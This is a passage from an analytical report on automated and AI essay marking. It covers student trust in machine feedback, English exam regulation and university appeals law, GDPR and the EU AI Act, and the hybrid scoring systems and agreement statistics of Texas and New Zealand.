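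Students say they want explanations. Braun and colleagues concluded that every machine assessment should come with one, and noted that their participants thought only human markers could provide it. But many technical explanations are no use to students. Hartmann and Hobert (2023), in *Explain AI-Based Essay Scorings without XAI*, complain that the people who use these systems often know nothing about AI and can't understand the explanations researchers design.

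A better test would give students reasons for their own marks, then ask whether they would accept the same system in an exam that counted. It would also compare the effect of an explanation with the effect of involving a human marker. The 340-student experiment could not do this because explanation was not one of its five features. Leidorf-Tidå, in *Accepting Algorithmic Assessments*, describes a choice experiment that varies both transparency and the teacher's involvement, for students and teachers at eight Dutch universities.

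### The wish to be read by a person

Some objections to machine marking have nothing to do with explanations. OpRaise tested three language models and also held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students from the universities in its study. Participants described an unwritten "social contract" in which students do the work, academics engage with it, and each respects the other. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. A student at Manchester Metropolitan University imagined working hard on an essay, getting terrible AI feedback and feeling that the work "hasn't been received by anyone of importance".

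That student's complaint is that nobody read the essay, so even a perfect explanation of the mark would not help. If many students feel this way, opacity does not explain their objection, and they would raise it even against a scorer that experts could fully interpret.

The focus groups consisted of eleven students who had volunteered to discuss AI in universities, so they can't show how common the feeling is. In the University of Cambridge press release, a member of the team said that "many students" would feel cheated, but the report said "some". The focus groups are more useful for identifying reasons that a questionnaire might not have listed.

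Participants tolerated differences between human markers, and many welcomed human subjectivity as a fair and important part of assessment, but they were less willing to accept variation from AI. This would be a problem for a university that used more than one model, since OpRaise's three models all agreed on the degree band for only 56 per cent of assignments. The double standard is defensible, because students may see a disagreement between two academics as two expert readings of an essay, but take a disagreement between two programs as a sign that at least one is faulty.

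Some of the distrust was directed at the universities. Staff suspected that managers would use AI to cut jobs, and students were unsure whether their degrees were good value and whether their universities' procedures were fair. Some participants agreed that people might have more confidence in "a specialised marking tool" with "high reliability" than in "AI marking", but none of the models OpRaise tested fitted that description.

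### Whether comments are easier to accept than marks

The programming students' answers partly support Morris and Morris's view that comments would cause fewer problems of confidence than marks. Across both groups, the average answer was about 1.0 for using the grader's feedback to prepare for exams and 0.8 for letting it mark the exams. Some students wrote that the grader was fine for practice but that a person should check marks that counted.

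Many students use automated feedback without fully trusting it. *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* (Yu, 2026) cites a survey by Henderson and colleagues of 6,960 students at four Australian universities. Half had sought feedback from generative AI, but students found teachers' feedback more useful and more trustworthy. In Britain, HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* found that nearly all of the 1,054 full-time undergraduates surveyed used AI. Most students who object to AI marking therefore use AI themselves, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be their main reason.

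Students usually know where their feedback came from, so these surveys can't separate the quality of the comments from the effect of their source. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) cites an experiment by Er and colleagues that hid the source from students on a Java programming course. The students rated their instructor's comments as more useful than GPT-4's and improved their work more after reading them. The instructor's comments were apparently better than those of GPT-4, which is now an old model.

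OpRaise's markers wrote 100 to 200 words of feedback on each assignment, while the models wrote three to eight times as much, so length alone would have revealed which comments came from a model. When the researchers kept the comments to a similar length, focus group participants struggled to tell who had written them. Once they knew, they disagreed about which were better. Some valued longer and more detailed comments, and others thought so much feedback might put them off.

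Other studies have had very different results. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students in one setting correctly identified a large language model's comments only 51 per cent of the time, but students on a writing course were right every time. They found the instructor's comments highly personal and the AI's formulaic. In *AI-Generated Versus Human Supervisor Feedback on Medical Students' Clinical Clerkship Logs*, a Japanese study, students and supervisors identified the source of every comment even though the researchers had removed the labels and shuffled the order. A teacher who has watched a student work can mention details that were not available to the model, which may reveal who wrote the comments even when they are the same length.

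To isolate the effect of the source, Yu gave 52 advanced learners of Chinese at a university in China the same AI-written comments on an essay about smoking, but led some of them to believe that an experienced teacher had written the comments. Those students rated the comments higher on all seven measures, including accuracy and usefulness. None of the differences was statistically significant, so Yu's conclusion that the experiment shows a bias is too strong, although a study this small could easily have missed a moderate bias. Earlier experiments that Yu cites did find that students trusted comments less when they were labelled as coming from a computer or AI.

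Yu also had the students revise the essay, and those who thought the comments came from AI made significantly more changes. Yu suggests that they worried less about being judged and felt freer to experiment. However, the essay was not their own, so they had less reason to feel hurt or ignored than the student OpRaise quoted. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, a study of feedback at work, employees read identical feedback but were more willing to correct their mistakes when they believed a person had written it. That study asked people how willing they were, while Yu counted revisions, and people do not always act on feedback as they say they will.

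Learning the source can also change students' minds about comments they have already read. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* describes a study by Nazaretsky and colleagues in which students rated comments before and after finding out who wrote them. Their ratings of the AI comments fell, most of all for genuineness. Mistakes or missing explanations can't account for the drop, because the text was the same both times.

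Expertise alone does not explain which feedback students trust. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence, Peer, and Instructor Feedback Across Scientific Communication Assignments*, biology students who had made infographics rated comments from AI and from fellow students about equally on most measures, but they trusted their fellow students' comments more and used them more often. The gap may be specific to that task, since ratings were more similar for a longer written assignment.

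Some studies find no preference for human feedback. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) cites one in which students trusted AI feedback more than a teacher's and another in which preferences were evenly split. It also notes that students tend to assume good comments come from human experts. When students give higher ratings to comments they believe are human, they may believe this because the comments seemed good, so the belief may not have caused the higher ratings. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026) cites a review of 41 studies that found no significant overall difference in learning between AI and human feedback, although students tended to view human feedback more favourably.

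Morris and Morris were therefore probably right that comments are easier to introduce than marks, but students distrust both, with different effects. When a student ignores a comment out of distrust, the comment is wasted, and a university that judged automated feedback by the absence of complaints could easily miss this.

### What students like about machines

The advantages of machine marking that students mentioned most in a survey by Braun and colleagues were speed and consistency. Daronkola and colleagues found that speed mattered more when students imagined taking a course to meet a requirement, while those who imagined studying for their own development put more weight on detailed feedback and recognition of creativity. A student who needs only a pass may be happy with a quick result from a machine.

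As a group, the students in Orgill and colleagues' study had no real preference between instant machine feedback and waiting a week for a person's. Orgill and colleagues report that the students preferred the machine feedback, but the averages in the table are almost exactly neutral. Individual answers varied widely, which means many students felt strongly one way or the other. One said the grader was very helpful when they were studying late and nobody was available to reply. Another felt less "afraid and clueless" after using it. An excellent marker might not offer that benefit, because asking a person for help can be embarrassing.

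Machine marking might also protect students from a marker's prejudices. In Braun and colleagues' study, former teaching assistants worried about emotions influencing marks, and some students thought a good relationship with the marker could lead to a more generous mark. Students without such a relationship have a reason to prefer a machine, whose marks wouldn't depend on one. Some participants in OpRaise's focus groups also thought AI might make marking less subjective.

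Some of this trust is misplaced. Almost all of Braun and colleagues' students thought AI assessment was objective, but a scorer can be perfectly consistent and still give lower marks to one group. The TOEFL results suggest this may happen to speakers of some languages. Better information about neural graders could therefore make some students trust them less. That would be a good outcome for an honest institution, but the St Andrews argument assumes that transparency will increase trust.

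### Whether students' doubts hold institutions back

The last step in the St Andrews argument has the least evidence. Studies of what students think can't show why an exam board made its decision. Texas, for example, could introduce automated scoring without first gaining pupils' trust.

Universities have more reason than exam boards to care whether students trust machine marking, because students can choose where and what to study. Daronkola and colleagues asked about students' willingness to enrol in a unit that used AI-assisted marking. OpRaise's participants agreed that a lack of human contact could stop students attending and cause staff to leave. However, these are predictions and hypothetical choices. Braun and colleagues admit that students might change their minds, in either direction, when a real exam is at stake.

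OpRaise's advisers, including academics, students and a Google researcher, insisted that markers keep final authority over marks. Their concerns included trust, explainability, validity, fairness and the educational value of assessment. Universities evidently consider opacity and student confidence, but nothing in the report suggests that these outweigh the other concerns. OpRaise's recommendation of caution starts from the models' poor accuracy.

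Student confidence does not seem to be the main obstacle. In the 340-student experiment, students preferred marking by a person and an AI together even to marking by a person alone, so a university worried about their reaction could start with joint marking. Students may have too much faith in the human check, since Wonkhe describes an experiment in which Greek teachers were less likely to correct a harsh mark if they thought AI had given it. Even so, most universities have been more cautious than their students seem to require. Dickinson reports that university working groups argue over what counts as "student opinion" and how much control the university should have, while neglecting what he considers the bigger risk, which is to universities' protection against appeals.

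## Who must answer for a mark: exam rules, academic judgement and appeals

Exam boards in England need a person who can answer for a mark because the exam regulator defines an assessor as a person. Universities need one because their protection against complaints about marks depends on an academic having judged the work. If these requirements exist because automated scoring is opaque, an automated scorer that could fully explain its marks should satisfy them.

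### The wording of England's rule

Every organisation that awards regulated qualifications in England must follow Ofqual's conditions. Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of ..." and who judges, against set criteria, what level a student has reached. In *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023), Gateway Qualifications quoted this definition to the colleges that teach its courses and concluded that software can't be the sole marker because it is not a person who can make judgements. The restriction also applies when a college marks the work itself.

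Ofqual found that its existing rules already kept AI out, and in September 2023 it wrote to all awarding organisations to confirm this. Williamson quotes a condition from the 2017 edition of the rules, published well before ChatGPT, that requires boards to apply their criteria accurately and consistently, "regardless of the identity of the Assessor, Learner or Centre". Software that always gives the same essay the same mark might be more consistent than people. But assessors also have to understand the criteria, and Williamson argues that current language models lack understanding in the human sense.

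Machines have long marked multiple-choice tests, and Williamson's account of academic judgement suggests why this doesn't cause the same difficulty as machine marking of essays. Experts exercise their judgement when they write a multiple-choice question and its answer key, so any system that can read the student's choice can then do the marking. With an essay, much of the judgement has to happen when somebody reads the answer, because nobody could have written a key that covered it.

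### From the 2023 notice to the 2026 update

Jo Saxton, then Ofqual's chief regulator, had said publicly before the notice went out that Ofqual would not allow "relying solely on artificial intelligence" to mark students' work, according to Booth's *Ofqual*, a Schools Week report. She did see a place for AI in spotting errors by human markers, 70,000 of whom marked 15 million scripts that year.

Ofqual (2024) gave four reasons for its view in a policy paper the following April. The first was that its rules require a human judgement in marking decisions. The others were concerns that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how a system awards marks could make the results unfair. Ofqual called its approach precautionary and pointed out that employers and universities rely on the roughly 11 million certificates the qualifications system issues each year.

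The same policy covered remote invigilation, where software watches students taking an exam at home or elsewhere. Ofqual had told awarding organisations in December 2023 that AI was unlikely to comply with the rules as the sole invigilator, for similar reasons. An invigilation system doesn't award marks, so the difficulty of explaining a mark can't be the reason for this position. Ofqual seems wary of leaving people out of any decision that could seriously affect a student's result.

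In a working paper of January 2026, Williamson kept the bar on using AI as the sole marker but welcomed other uses. People could remain the primary markers while a machine scored the same scripts as a check, or flagged unusual answers for review. AI could also help to train markers. Williamson accepted that there are principled arguments for using AI-generated marks in high-stakes exams "in the right conditions and with the right safeguards in place", but found that the evidence did not yet support a general case.

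The paper is less clear about how much human involvement is enough. Williamson mostly writes that AI can't be the "sole" marker, but in one passage the wording is "sole or primary marker". The difference matters for hybrid scoring, in which a machine scores every response and human markers see only a selection, because the machine is then the primary marker but not the sole one. Williamson doesn't settle whether people who only monitor the statistics of machine marks would provide meaningful oversight, and calls this a key question for regulation.

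Ofqual updated its policy on regulating artificial intelligence on 16 July 2026. The new summary gives more attention to efficiency, productivity and growth than the old one did, and the business secretary had joined the education and technology secretaries in requesting the paper. The five objectives are still fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation. In the announcement, which the teachers' association BATOD reposted as *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, Ofqual wrote that its regulatory approach "remains the same". The update therefore changed the emphasis but did not move towards allowing machine-only marking.

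Ofqual's *Regulatory efficiency report 2026* (2026), published a week before the update, records that Ofqual had asked awarding organisations whether regulation was a barrier to innovative uses of AI. Some in the industry evidently think it is. RM's *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* notes that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements appear to allow. RM has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells an assessment platform and is adding AI marking to it.

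In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association, the professional body for digital assessment, argued that regulation should develop alongside the evidence instead of acting as "a barrier to progress", and that human marking is not perfectly consistent either. Its main example was a project with more than 91 per cent agreement with benchmark marks across tens of thousands of responses, in which people reviewed the responses the system was less confident about. The association did not say what kind of questions these were, which matters because 91 per cent agreement would be remarkable for long essays but ordinary for one-word answers.

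### What a student would be appealing against

In January 2026, Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, warned Parliament's education committee that the appeals system, in which students can request a second human review, would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker (Heart, *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*, 2026). He also said that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark.

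An appeal against a human mark is fairly simple in principle. For GCSEs, the exams English students take at 16, and for A levels, a second marker reviews the script and changes the mark only to correct an error. Several marks may be defensible for an essay, so an error there means a mark that no marker could reasonably have given. The reviewer doesn't have to know how the first marker reached the mark, but does have to decide whether that marker's academic judgement was reasonable. If a neural grader gave the first mark, there was no academic judgement to review.

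If a student appeals a machine's mark, the board could run the essay through the grader again, but this would either produce the same mark or show that the grader was inconsistent. It could instead ask a person to mark the essay from scratch, roughly as Texas does when it rescores an essay on request. Only students who appealed would then get a human judgement.

That arrangement could be unfair if the grader's errors followed a pattern. The language models in the OpRaise study, for example, marked strong work too low and weak work too high. If an exam grader did the same, strong students would have good reason to appeal and weak students would have none, so reviews would correct the low marks but not the inflated ones. Strong students who didn't know they could appeal, or whose schools wouldn't pay for it, would be left with marks that were too low.

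The hardest appeals would be those that revealed a fault in the grader, and these are where opacity would do the most damage to an appeals system. If the board couldn't tell which other scripts the fault had affected, one successful appeal could cast doubt on thousands of results that students had already used to get university places.

A board could still offer every student who appeals a new mark from a human examiner while its engineers looked for the cause, so the difficulty does not necessarily rule out machine marking. Ofqual's officials acknowledge that they don't yet know what a student's right to challenge a mark would mean when a machine had awarded it, and that there is "much more work to do" before anyone can agree on an answer.

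### Academic judgement in universities

Universities award their own degrees, so Ofqual's rule does not stop them from using a machine to mark essays. Their difficulty comes from the law on complaints. In England and Wales, a student who has exhausted a university's procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the OIA from considering complaints so far as they concern "matters of academic judgment". A student can complain that the university lost a page of an essay or broke its own rules, but not that the essay deserved 68 instead of 62. The courts have taken a similar approach.

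In October 2026 Jim Dickinson argued in Wonkhe that universities could unknowingly lose the protection of academic judgement, which he called their "get out of jail free card". The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential", and a decision doesn't qualify merely because an academic made it. A draft of the OIA's new rules goes further, describing academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the appropriate expertise can make.

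Dickinson reasons that academic judgement is protected because an expert has looked at the work and formed a view. Students can't dispute that view, but they can question whether anyone formed one, because who or what decided a mark is a question of fact, which the OIA can investigate. If the OIA found that a language model had produced the mark and no academic had really considered the essay, the university couldn't defend the mark as an academic judgement.

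The closest case so far involved an MBA student who believed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it. In a summary that Dickinson dates to July 2025, the OIA accepted that the marker's description of the marking should outweigh the output of an AI-detection tool. The university won because the marker could describe reading and judging the dissertation. A marker who had started from a model's draft would have to give a different account, and Dickinson presumes the university's defence would change too.

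The case concerned feedback, and the OIA did not find that anyone had used AI, so it doesn't establish that a university would lose in those circumstances. A student also wouldn't automatically get a higher mark if the university lost the protection. The OIA would probably look at how the university had reached the mark, and the natural remedy would be for an academic to read the essay properly. That would take little time for one student, but if a department had marked a whole year group in the same way, every student in it could make the same complaint.

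Universities usually answer that a member of staff will check the machine's mark and sign it off. Whether that preserves academic judgement depends on what the person does. Williamson cites legal research in which AI counts as the decision-maker whenever a person accepts its decision without challenge, even if that person formally puts it into effect. On this view, the academic would have to read the essay and be prepared to disagree with the mark before signing it off, which takes much of the time the university had hoped to save.

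Under the OIA's definition, the protection for academic judgement covers matters on which an expert's opinion is essential. A university that lets software award marks is acting as though an expert's opinion is not essential, and more accurate software will make it harder to argue otherwise. Universities might reply that experts wrote the mark scheme and approved the system, much as they write the answer key for a multiple-choice test. That argument is untested, and it is weaker for essays because much of the judgement happens during reading.

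### Data protection law and the EU's AI Act

Data protection law also applies to marking. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant who wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. It held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A result that decides whether someone gets a qualification very likely meets that test, though the mark for one minor piece of coursework may not.

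The GDPR allows such decisions only when a contract makes them necessary, when national or EU law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. An institution relying on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Consent is a doubtful basis for a compulsory exam, because students who refused might have no other way to get the qualification.

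Two later rulings make it harder to meet these requirements with a token check or a technical document. In December 2023 the court held that a German credit agency was making an automated decision when it calculated a person's score, if lenders relied heavily on that score when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a neural grader's mark might count as an automated decision even if a member of staff confirmed it. In February 2025 the court held that people can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A complex mathematical formula is not enough, so an exam board could not meet such a demand by giving the student its grader's weights.

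British law used to contain almost the same restriction, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened it from February 2026. Organisations in the UK may now make significant automated decisions on a wider range of legal grounds, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The stricter rule still applies to sensitive information, such as data about health or religion. This could cover some essays, since students sometimes write about their own illness or faith. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement".

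As a result, data protection law is now a weaker barrier in England than Ofqual's rule, which would still prevent an exam board that met every requirement of the 2025 Act from using a machine as its sole marker. A university that automated its marking would give students new grounds for challenge. Students can't ask the OIA to reconsider an academic's view of their work, but they would have a legal right under the Act to contest a significant mark given by a machine alone.

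The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes beyond personal data and regulates AI systems themselves. It classes AI that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk, along with AI for uses such as recruitment, because the results can shape a person's life. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and override their output. Anyone seriously affected by a decision based on such a system can ask for a clear explanation of the part the system played.

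European regulators, like Ofqual, treat machine marking as a lesser risk when a person has marked the work first. Under the Act, a system may escape the high-risk class if it only checks work that people have already done and doesn't profile individuals. The Act's introductory text gives the example of software that compares a teacher's marks with their usual pattern and flags possible inconsistencies.

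The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as marking, so a testing body can't rely on the original date. These duties can't explain why institutions held back in 2023, before the Act passed.

### Whether a fully explainable scorer would satisfy the rules

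If a company built an essay scorer that explained every mark truthfully and completely, in words a student could follow, that would remove Ofqual's objection about transparency. It would also solve the worst problem with appeals, because a board could trace a fault and find the other scripts it had affected. The explanations would also help an institution meet its duties under the GDPR and the AI Act.

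Even a scorer that could fully explain its marks could not be the sole marker in England, because it would not be a person. Williamson cites a philosophical account on which academic judgement is a mental activity that applies concepts to the product of someone else's thinking. On this account, a system without concepts could not make such a judgement, and its explanation might even show that it had calculated the mark. In Europe, the AI Act would still class the scorer as high-risk, and the GDPR would still restrict decisions made without human involvement.

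Ofqual's 2024 policy leaves room for some simple scorers. It treats computer marking as a "non-AI" system when human experts clearly set the marking matrices, which set out how to award marks, and the software can't go beyond them. Dyson reported in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* that Bauckham returned to this concern in a speech in the summer of 2026, warning that AI can "extend beyond the rules initially set by humans" in cases nobody anticipated. Most feature-based engines are hard to classify, because experts choose the features but a statistical procedure sets the weights. An essay scorer whose every weight came from an examiner might qualify as non-AI, but it would probably be crude and would still have to meet the conditions on accuracy.

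In universities, full explanations might increase the risk of complaints. If a scorer reported that an essay had lost marks for twelve grammatical errors, a student could count them and find only nine. The OIA can examine a factual dispute like that. An academic's view that the argument was "competent but unoriginal" is much harder to challenge, even though it explains less.

England's experience in 2020 also suggests that people may reject a method they can inspect. After the pandemic cancelled that summer's exams, Ofqual awarded A-level grades using a statistical model based partly on teachers' rankings of their students and on each school's past results. It published a detailed description of the model on results day, but students protested, and within a week the government had abandoned the model's grades in favour of teachers' own. Many students objected to being judged by their school's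 record instead of their own work. That objection wouldn't apply to an essay scorer, but Williamson mentions the reaction to that period's changes as a warning about public confidence.

The rules also allow AI to be opaque when a person makes the judgement. Ofqual welcomes work on using AI to check human marking, and its definition of an assessor does not require that AI to be explainable. A board could use a neural grader to score every script and flag marks that looked wrong, even if the board could not explain any of the grader's scores, as long as people awarded the marks and decided what to do about the flags.

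## How testing bodies divide the work between machine and marker

Texas and New Zealand both use hybrid scoring, so markers read only some of the answers. A marker's score always replaces the machine's. Texas sends markers a random sample, plus the answers its engine is most likely to have scored wrongly. In New Zealand, markers concentrate on students close to the pass mark.

### How Texas scores an essay

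Texas introduced hybrid scoring for its state school tests, known as STAAR, in December 2023. The reading and writing test for each grade from third to tenth includes an essay. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) sets out the rules. Its *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives the results for April 2024, when students submitted 3.2 million essays and 6.5 million short answers.

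Cambium, which built the engine, first trains a provisional version on answers from trials of the same questions, using about 3,000 human-scored responses according to the Texas Tribune. Markers then score a random tenth of the answers from the real exam, and Cambium retrains the engine on the first of these they return. In 2024 it used between 2,515 and 8,144 essays per question, with 15 per cent kept back for testing, and then scored every answer again.

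Some essays get a zero without anyone reading them. Simple rules pick out those that are blank, contain eight words or fewer, consist mostly of Spanish or repeated text, or copy at least 80 per cent of their text from the test paper. In April 2024, about 10 per cent of all essays and nearly 16 per cent of third-grade essays got a zero this way.

Unusual essays go to expert markers. The engine flags an essay if too many of its words are missing from the training essays, or if it is very short but has scored well. The experts gave zeros to nearly all the essays with unfamiliar words, so the agency is considering whether people need to read them. Essays flagged for unusual scores got a wide range of marks.

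The engine also flags essays when its mark looks doubtful. Texas adds together the scores of two markers, and the engine imitates this with two models, one trained on the first marker's scores and one on the second's. Each model gives a probability for every possible score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model gives an essay's ideas a 0.6 chance of scoring 1 and a 0.3 chance of scoring 2, and the other model reverses these. Both leave 0.1 for a score of 0. The chance that the two scores add up to 3 is:

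(0.6 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.45

The essay gets 3 out of 6 because that is the most likely total, although the engine puts its probability below 50%. A separate statistical model uses patterns like this to estimate how likely the engine's mark is to match a marker's. The tenth of essays with the lowest confidence go to markers. Because the threshold is a percentile, it controls how many essays markers get but not how accurate the remaining marks are. If the engine did badly on a question, markers would still get only about a tenth of the essays.

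When people score an essay, two markers read it without seeing the engine's score, and an expert settles any difference of more than one point. People scored 28.2 per cent of all answers in April 2024, partly because the provisional and retrained engines each flagged their own doubtful cases. The agency required people to score at least 25 per cent of answers for each grade and subject, but the tenth-grade test fell short, at 24.7 per cent. People score every answer in the Spanish-language tests.

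### How closely the Texas engine matches markers

Cambium evaluated its own engine, so some caution is warranted, but the evidence is unusually good because the sample was random. Markers scored about 288,000 essays in the sample without knowing the engine's marks. The table shows how often two scores matched exactly, averaged over the eight essay questions. The agency calls one of the engine's two models "classical".

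| | Ideas, random sample | Conventions, random sample | Ideas, low confidence | Conventions, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two markers | 64% | 69% | 54% | 55% |
| Classical model and a marker | 66% | 67% | 53% | 51% |
| Other model and a marker | 69% | 72% | 55% | 56% |

In the random sample, the other model matched a marker more often than two markers matched each other, on every question and for both parts of the mark. This is a fairer test than the usual comparison with an average of two markers, which Uto criticised. The result still slightly overstates the model's agreement with markers, because about a sixth of the sample had been used to retrain and test it.

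Human markers also disagreed with each other more often about essays the machine scored with low confidence, so these essays are hard for people to score too. A marker's decision on one of them is less certain than "human-checked" suggests.

In the random sample, the engine's total for ideas differed from the markers' total by at least two points out of six on about 10 per cent of essays. The rate should be lower among essays that kept a machine mark, because markers took over the most doubtful ones. But more than two million essays kept a machine mark in April 2024, so even a much lower rate would affect many students.

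The second model determines how far these results apply to neural graders. The engine uses measures of grammar, spelling and sentence variety, and features that represent meaning. Lorié and Dadey's account of Cambium's use of language models since 2020 suggests that the second model is neural. Even so, Texas's final marks come from a mixed engine backed by human markers, so they are not direct evidence of how a neural grader performs alone.

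### Zero scores and the Dallas rescoring

The April 2024 sample gives little support to critics who blamed Texas's scoring engine for a rise in zero scores on written answers after its introduction. For ideas, the engine's marks averaged 2.47 out of 6 and the markers' 2.41. For conventions, the averages were 1.80 and 1.81 out of 4. An engine that gave undeserved zeros on a large scale would probably have had a clearly lower average than the markers.

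These figures leave out the automatic zeros and come from retrained engines in a later exam, so they can't show what happened in December 2023. The mark scheme could also produce many zeros whether a person or an engine applied it. An essay with a controlling idea can still get 0 for ideas if it has little development and no introduction or conclusion, and a 0 for ideas also means a 0 for conventions.

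A school district can ask for a person to rescore an answer, for a fee that the agency waives if the score changes. When Dallas's school district had a selection of answers rescored, about a third of the marks went up. This is good evidence that some students had been marked too low, and a good reason to offer rescoring, but it does not mean that the engine marks a third of all answers too low.

Suppose markers would raise the scores of 500 out of 10,000 answers if they rechecked them all. Teachers who know their students look through the results and submit 600 answers whose scores seem too low, including 200 of the 500. A third of the submitted scores then go up, although markers would raise only 5 per cent of all the scores. The fee encourages this selection because a district has little reason to submit an answer it thinks was scored correctly.

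Some marks would go up on re-marking even if a person had given the original score. In Texas's random sample, the two markers gave different scores for ideas on 36 per cent of answers. If half of those differences were upwards, replacing one marker's score with the other's would raise about 18 per cent of scores. An answer that originally got a zero can only keep that score or get a higher one. To find the engine's error rate, people have to score a random sample of answers blind, as Texas does with a tenth of its answers.

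A separate rescoring of text-entry questions in Texas, reported in September 2026, did not involve the engine, so it is not evidence about how well the engine scores essays.

### New Zealand's pass-or-fail writing test

New Zealand uses automated scoring in a literacy writing test that students must pass to get the national school qualification. Most take it in Year 10, at 14 or 15, and they can resit it. They write one piece of about 150 words and another of 250 to 300. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) wanted to return results sooner, so that schools had more time before the next sitting to help students who had failed.

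NZQA tested a commercial engine on about 36,000 scripts from September 2024 that people had already marked. The engine and the markers agreed about 80 per cent of the time on whether the student had passed. 1News' *AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025) reported that Grant Klinkum, NZQA's chief executive, considered this the same as human marking. According to NZQA's *Official Information Act Request* (2025), agreement was 87 per cent when people checked the marking of end-of-year exams and 75 per cent when they checked schools' own assessments. NZQA used these figures for comparison, but they don't show how often two people would agree on the writing test.

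In a March 2025 email, Klinkum estimated how much human checking would improve agreement between machine and marker for 50,000 students. Without checking, agreement would be 80 per cent, leaving 10,000 students with a different result from the one a marker would have given. If markers rechecked the 5,000 responses closest to the pass boundary, agreement would rise to 83 per cent, leaving 8,500. Rechecking 20,000 would raise it to 93 per cent, leaving 3,500. A small check would therefore have made little difference, and NZQA planned to recheck a large number of responses.

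The engine went live in May 2025 on more than 55,000 assessments. Markers, who could not see the engine's scores, re-marked responses that it had scored within 1.5 points of the pass boundary or with low confidence. If one of a student's two pieces met either condition, markers read both. NZQA's *May 2025 Automated text scoring results* reports that markers re-marked 20,128 responses, over 36 per cent of the total.

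Sending essays scored near the pass mark to a human marker makes sense for a test with only two outcomes. A two-point error makes no difference to a student who has passed by ten, but it can fail a student who should have passed by one. Essays the machine scores with low confidence still need a human marker too, because the machine can be badly wrong about an essay it places far from the pass mark.

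Results came out 3.5 weeks sooner. Klinkum expected no savings in the short to medium term, because connecting the engine to NZQA's existing systems would cost more than the engine saved on markers. Faster results can therefore be a good reason for a testing body to automate its marking, even if automation doesn't save money.

NZQA told the public that the process was at least as accurate as human marking. The pilot does not establish this for the machine alone, and most of the live scripts had no human mark to compare with. The machine's pass or fail decisions on those scripts were probably more accurate than its decisions overall, because the scripts were further from the pass-fail boundary.

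### From a commercial engine to a neural grader

The 2025 results are weak evidence about neural graders because it is unclear whether any part of NZQA's engine was neural. NZQA did not name its supplier. It described the engine as a "unimetric model", different from a large language model, and said it had a "rule-based system" trained on earlier students' answers.

In May 2026, NZQA replaced the commercial engine with its own neural model. Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026), in *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, explain that it uses a large version of DeBERTa, trained on human-marked scripts, with a separate model for each length of answer. Other language models screen for off-topic answers and content that raises safety concerns. A neural grader was therefore awarding marks in a public examination three years after Morris and Morris wrote that such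 systems had not left the research phase.

Dong, Darr and Lawes work at the New Zealand Council for Educational Research, which NZQA commissioned to review the model. The council is independent of NZQA, though School News reports that it offers its own machine-marked writing test. Their February review covered scripts from May 2025, which the new model had scored, but its scores were not used as the students' marks. A second review, *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026), came out in August and covered the model's first live use. Markers and the model scored each piece for accuracy, content, language and structure.

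| | May 2025 scripts | May 2026 scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement on each criterion | 79.7% | 79.6% |
| QWK on each criterion | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| QWK, male students | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| QWK, female students | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Retraining may explain some of the rise in QWK, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, but the reviewers also switched from a four-point scale in the first year to a five-point scale in the second. In 2026 the model's total score, out of 16, was within one point of the marker's on 84.5 per cent of scripts. The model was slightly harsher than the marker, by an average of 0.29 points.

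In February, Dong and colleagues wrote that the model agreed with markers more closely than markers typically agree with each other. Their figure for agreement between markers, a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of about 0.6, came from other writing assessments. Neither review measured how often two people agreed on these scripts, so the comparison is much weaker than the one in Texas.

#### Outliers and cut-off answers

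The February review found six essays on which the model and the marker differed by more than two points on a criterion. The reviewers read them and found that the model had received only part of each essay because the rest had gone missing somewhere in NZQA's systems, so even a perfect grader would have given the wrong mark.

ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026), a technical review that NZQA published in March, found a related risk. NZQA did not have direct access to students' final answers, so it rebuilt them from snapshots taken at intervals of 30 seconds to five minutes. It had no way to confirm which snapshot the student had meant to submit. Using the wrong version could affect human marking too, and comparing human and machine marks would not reveal the error if both were based on that version.

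In August, Dong and Darr found that 254 of 129,624 pairs of criterion marks, or about 0.2 per cent, differed by two points or more. Only 19 differed by three or four points. They recommended investigating these cases, especially any that the model had not flagged as low confidence.

#### Gender and other groups

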